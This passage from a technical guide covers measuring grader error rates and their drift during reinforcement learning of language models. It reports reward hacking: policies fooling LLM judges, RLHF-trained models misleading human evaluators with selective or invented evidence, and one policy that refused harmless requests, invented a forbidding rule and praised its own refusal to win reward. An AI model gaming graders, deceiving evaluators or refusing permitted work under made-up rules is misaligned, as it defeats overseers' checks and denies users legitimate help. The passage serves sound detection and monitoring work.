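The developer should estimate an FPR for each type of wrong output and weight it by how often the current policy produces that type. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about one example of a pattern that occurs in 1% of outputs, which is too few to measure how often the grader accepts it. A better method is to estimate the pattern's frequency from a few thousand outputs and then run the grader on many examples of it. Experts aren't needed to judge these examples if they are clearly worthless. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 outputs probably has a frequency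 below 0.075%, which means at most about 0.2 examples per step, on average, at 256 outputs a step.

The acceptance rate must also be measured on the route the output takes through the grader. In a cascade, an answer with no number always fails the checker, so the judge alone decides whether it earns a reward. Such answers also make up a larger share of the outputs that reach the judge than of all outputs. If the checker accepts 75% of all outputs, a pattern that makes up 2% of the total makes up 8% of what the judge reviews.

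In a conjunction, a trick in the paragraph earns a reward only if the estimate also passes:

exposure = outputs per step × share with the pattern × checker's acceptance rate for those outputs × judge's acceptance rate for those the checker accepts.

Suppose 2% of the paragraphs contain a phrase that makes the judge accept them 61% of the time. If the checker accepts 20% of the estimates with this phrase, the exposure is 0.6. If the policy gets better at the calculation, so that the checker accepts 80%, the exposure rises to 2.5, even though the phrase is no more common and the grader hasn't changed. A conjunction may therefore protect against tricks in the paragraph early in training, but much less as the policy improves.

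Giving the judge a smaller weight in a weighted sum doesn't always weaken the policy's incentive to fool it. If the judge's part counts for 40% of the score and every estimate in a group is wrong, the rewards are 0 or 0.4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the 0.4, so a trick that fools the judge has the same advantage as it would if the judge were the only grader. This is most likely on hard tasks, where all the estimates in a group are often wrong.

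Exposure shows which error the policy is likely to find first, but not how much damage it will do. To estimate the damage, the developer needs to calculate the pattern's conditional advantage from expert labels on outputs with and without it. A confident closing sentence that mostly appears in sound analyses might only stop the policy from improving. Reporting results without running the analysis could lead to a collapse, so it would be more urgent to fix even if its exposure were somewhat lower.

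## Measuring the grader again as the policy changes

Error rates measured before training describe how the grader handles the untrained policy's outputs. These rates can change during training even if the policy never finds an exploit, because the policy's ordinary mistakes change too.

### Why the rates drift

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B (these rates are its FPR for each model). The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty probably don't explain much of the gap. The weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones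 tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

Judges recognised fewer of the correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they tried to solve the problems themselves and failed. In mathematics and the other subjects, difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong solutions they rejected. As a policy improves in training, its mistakes become subtler and more of its correct outputs come from hard tasks, so both of the judge's error rates can rise.

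However, Zhou and colleagues compared finished models without training any. Their judges also had no reference answer, and Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis that graders with one drift too. On the drug task, a judge that compares the estimate with 4.2 should drift less than one that decides whether the paragraph's reasoning is sound.

The evidence from training is mixed. With the tolerance error that Egashira and colleagues built in, the FPR rose to nearly 100%. The share of rewarded programs that failed Zhang's extended tests did not grow, but the FPR can rise even when that share stays flat. If the grader accepts every correct output and 15% of its acceptances are wrong, its FPR is 18% at a solve rate of 50% and 41% at a solve rate of 70%. The first of Zhang's models improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so any such rise was probably small.

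People's error rates also change as the policy trains. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to check an answer about a long passage or 10 minutes to check a program. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41% of the original model's answers and 65% of the trained model's. For programs, the FPR rose by 18 points. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it taught them to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Experts who label outputs late in training therefore need plenty of time, the patient records and a way to run the agent's code.

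### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured drift during training with an exploitation rate. Of the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the last checkpoint, it is the share that all three members of their panel reject. For each criterion with weight w, let N be 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let R be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Otherwise each is 0. Then

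exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × R) / Σ(w × N).

If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria on the drug task and the panel unanimously rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

They calculated it every 25 steps on 300 test prompts in each domain.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

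With the weak judge in medicine, two larger policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training used neither these rubrics nor this judge, so the results are good evidence that the weak judge was rewarding worse answers late in training.

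The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise without the judge making more mistakes. Suppose between the next two checkpoints the judge newly credits only 100 criteria and the panel rejects 60. The rate rises from 40% to 60%, although the number of wrong credits has fallen from 80 to 60. The policy also writes a new response at each checkpoint, so some criteria count as newly credited only by chance. Reporting the number of new credits and the number rejected makes the rate easier to interpret.

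The formula must also change for criteria with negative weights, which these rubrics didn't have. For the criterion against claiming proof, the developer should count a verdict of "no such claim" as credit.

### Cheaper signals

The exploitation rate needs three strong judges at every checkpoint. These signals cost less.

| Signal | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
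| Gap between training and reference reward | One stronger judge | The training judge becoming too generous overall | Errors that both judges make, and which criteria are affected |
| Overclaim fraction | The same judge's verdicts on each criterion | Which criteria the training judge wrongly credits | Errors that both judges make |
| Self-internalization gap | The rubric and the policy's own probabilities | When the policy stops getting better at meeting the rubric | The judge's error rates and faults in the rubric |

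*Rubric Dropout* tracked the first two every 20 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference. On HealthBench-Hard, the reference score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The researchers looked for a widening gap and ignored its size, because a judge that is too generous by a fixed amount would produce a constant gap.

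The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the reference rejects. When all criteria have equal weight, the reward gap equals this fraction minus the share that the training judge wrongly denies. The wrongly denied share was at most 3.1% at step 600, so the overclaim fraction and the reward gap were almost the same on average. The overclaim fraction has the advantage that a developer can break it down by criterion.

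These figures also give a rough estimate of the FPR's drift. If the criteria have equal weights and wrong denials are negligible, the training judge's FPR against the reference rose from at most 42%, when the gap was 29 points, to about 61% at the end, when the judge credited 44 of the 72 points that the reference denied.

To calculate the self-internalization gap, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses for each task. They then compared how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

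gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate, so the timing of the gap's peak is better evidence that it tracks the panel's reward. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other, long before the training reward, which kept rising almost to the end.

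On the drug task, this signal would be useful only for the paragraph. If the prompt contained the reference answer of 4.2, the policy could copy it.

### When the reference fails too

The reward gap gives no warning if the policy fools the reference as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first and were also trained on the reference's written reasoning.

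Policies trained with the direct judges eventually got nearly full marks from them while their reference scores fell, so the gap between the two scores exposed the problem. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, and the reference score began to climb much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one policy trained with the reasoning judges, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. In every output, it refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade the request, added a marker that looked like the end of the response, and then praised its own refusal.

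Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to target the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing half of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave this policy 89.6%, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. A reference judge from another developer can therefore be fooled by the same trick.

Measuring agreement before training the policy would not have predicted this either. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train this policy agreed with the reference slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter direct judge (0.86 against 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure). When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the reference's written reasoning, the policies trained with those judges fooled only the training judge. Training on that reasoning may have given the judge the same weaknesses as the reference.

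Reading even ten outputs would have revealed this trick, but a wrong analysis that looks sound is harder to spot. To catch such errors, experts have to label outputs from late in training, including some that both the judge and the reference accept. It isn't enough to check the panel against experts beforehand, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with older models' responses.

### A schedule for a hybrid grader

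How often to measure the grader depends on how quickly exploits appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for one feature, such as self-praise, so that the score without the bonus could serve as the reference. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring outputs passed set thresholds. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and the other two showed none. In five of those six, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. A developer who checks only every 200 steps could therefore miss most of the change while it is happening.

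The following schedule is an inference from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the four cells from the earlier sampling design, which group outputs by whether the checker and the judge each accept them.

| When | Routine checks | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of each cell, reference judge on about 300 outputs | Sample from all four cells |
| Every 25 steps | The same, and someone reads the ten highest-scoring outputs | None, unless a check changes sharply |
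| Halfway, and after any sharp change | The same | Sample from the cells that earn reward |
| At the checkpoint chosen for use | The same | Sample from all four cells |

One cell earns full reward in a conjunction, and three do in a cascade. In a cascade, the cell to watch most closely contains the outputs that only the judge accepts. If it suddenly grows, the policy may have found a way to fool the judge. Rejected outputs are less urgent to check midway through training, because policies often learn to avoid false negatives. They still matter at the end, because the false positive rate depends on them.

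Saving outputs and verdicts from every checkpoint lets experts find out when the FPR rose if the final labels show an increase. They should label old and new outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. Otherwise, a change in the experts' standards could look like a change in the grader.

Detecting a small rise takes many labels. Suppose the whole grader's FPR rises from 2% to 5% and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, this takes about 460 wrong outputs at each of the two checkpoints. The table shows how many outputs experts must label at each checkpoint to achieve this, assuming a recall of 90% and the same solve rate both times.

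| Solve rate | Labels on random outputs | Labels on accepted outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 580 | 140 |
| 50% | 930 | 460 |
| 80% | 2,300 | 1,760 |

Labelling only accepted outputs saves the most labels when the policy is weak. As the policy improves, false positives make up a smaller share of what the grader accepts, so the same rise in FPR takes more labels to detect. At a solve rate of 50%, about 115 labels on accepted outputs at each checkpoint would be enough to detect a rise in FPR to 10%. A team that can collect only 100 or so can therefore detect a large failure but not a small drift.

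These numbers hold only if each label comes from a different task. Zhang estimated from 2,821 programs that 47.6% of the disputed programs were wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 points, but resampling whole tasks gave an interval from 36% to 61%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give. Labeling one output from each of 400 tasks is therefore much better than labeling eight outputs from each of 50.

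The developer should report the raw counts for the checker, the judge and the whole grader at each labelled checkpoint, along with the cell sizes and the solve rate. The solve rate matters because a high FPR late in training doesn't always mean the policy has got worse. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for one step in ten, the faulty checker's FPR still rose to nearly 100% in most runs. But the policy mostly recovered in the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, because it learned to combine the trigger with correct working.

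The protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose for published studies overlaps with this schedule. They recommend measuring both error rates, or J and its margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, giving results for both the best and the final checkpoint, and testing the judge with adversarial outputs. Two measurements may be enough to compare studies, but a developer can't use them to catch problems during a run. The protocol also doesn't specify how many labels to collect, and it doesn't include measuring the errors of a hybrid's parts or how often both parts fail together.

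In other respects the protocol includes more than the schedule does, such as runs with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without such a run, a developer could take a gain as evidence that the grader works when the gain has little to do with the grader.
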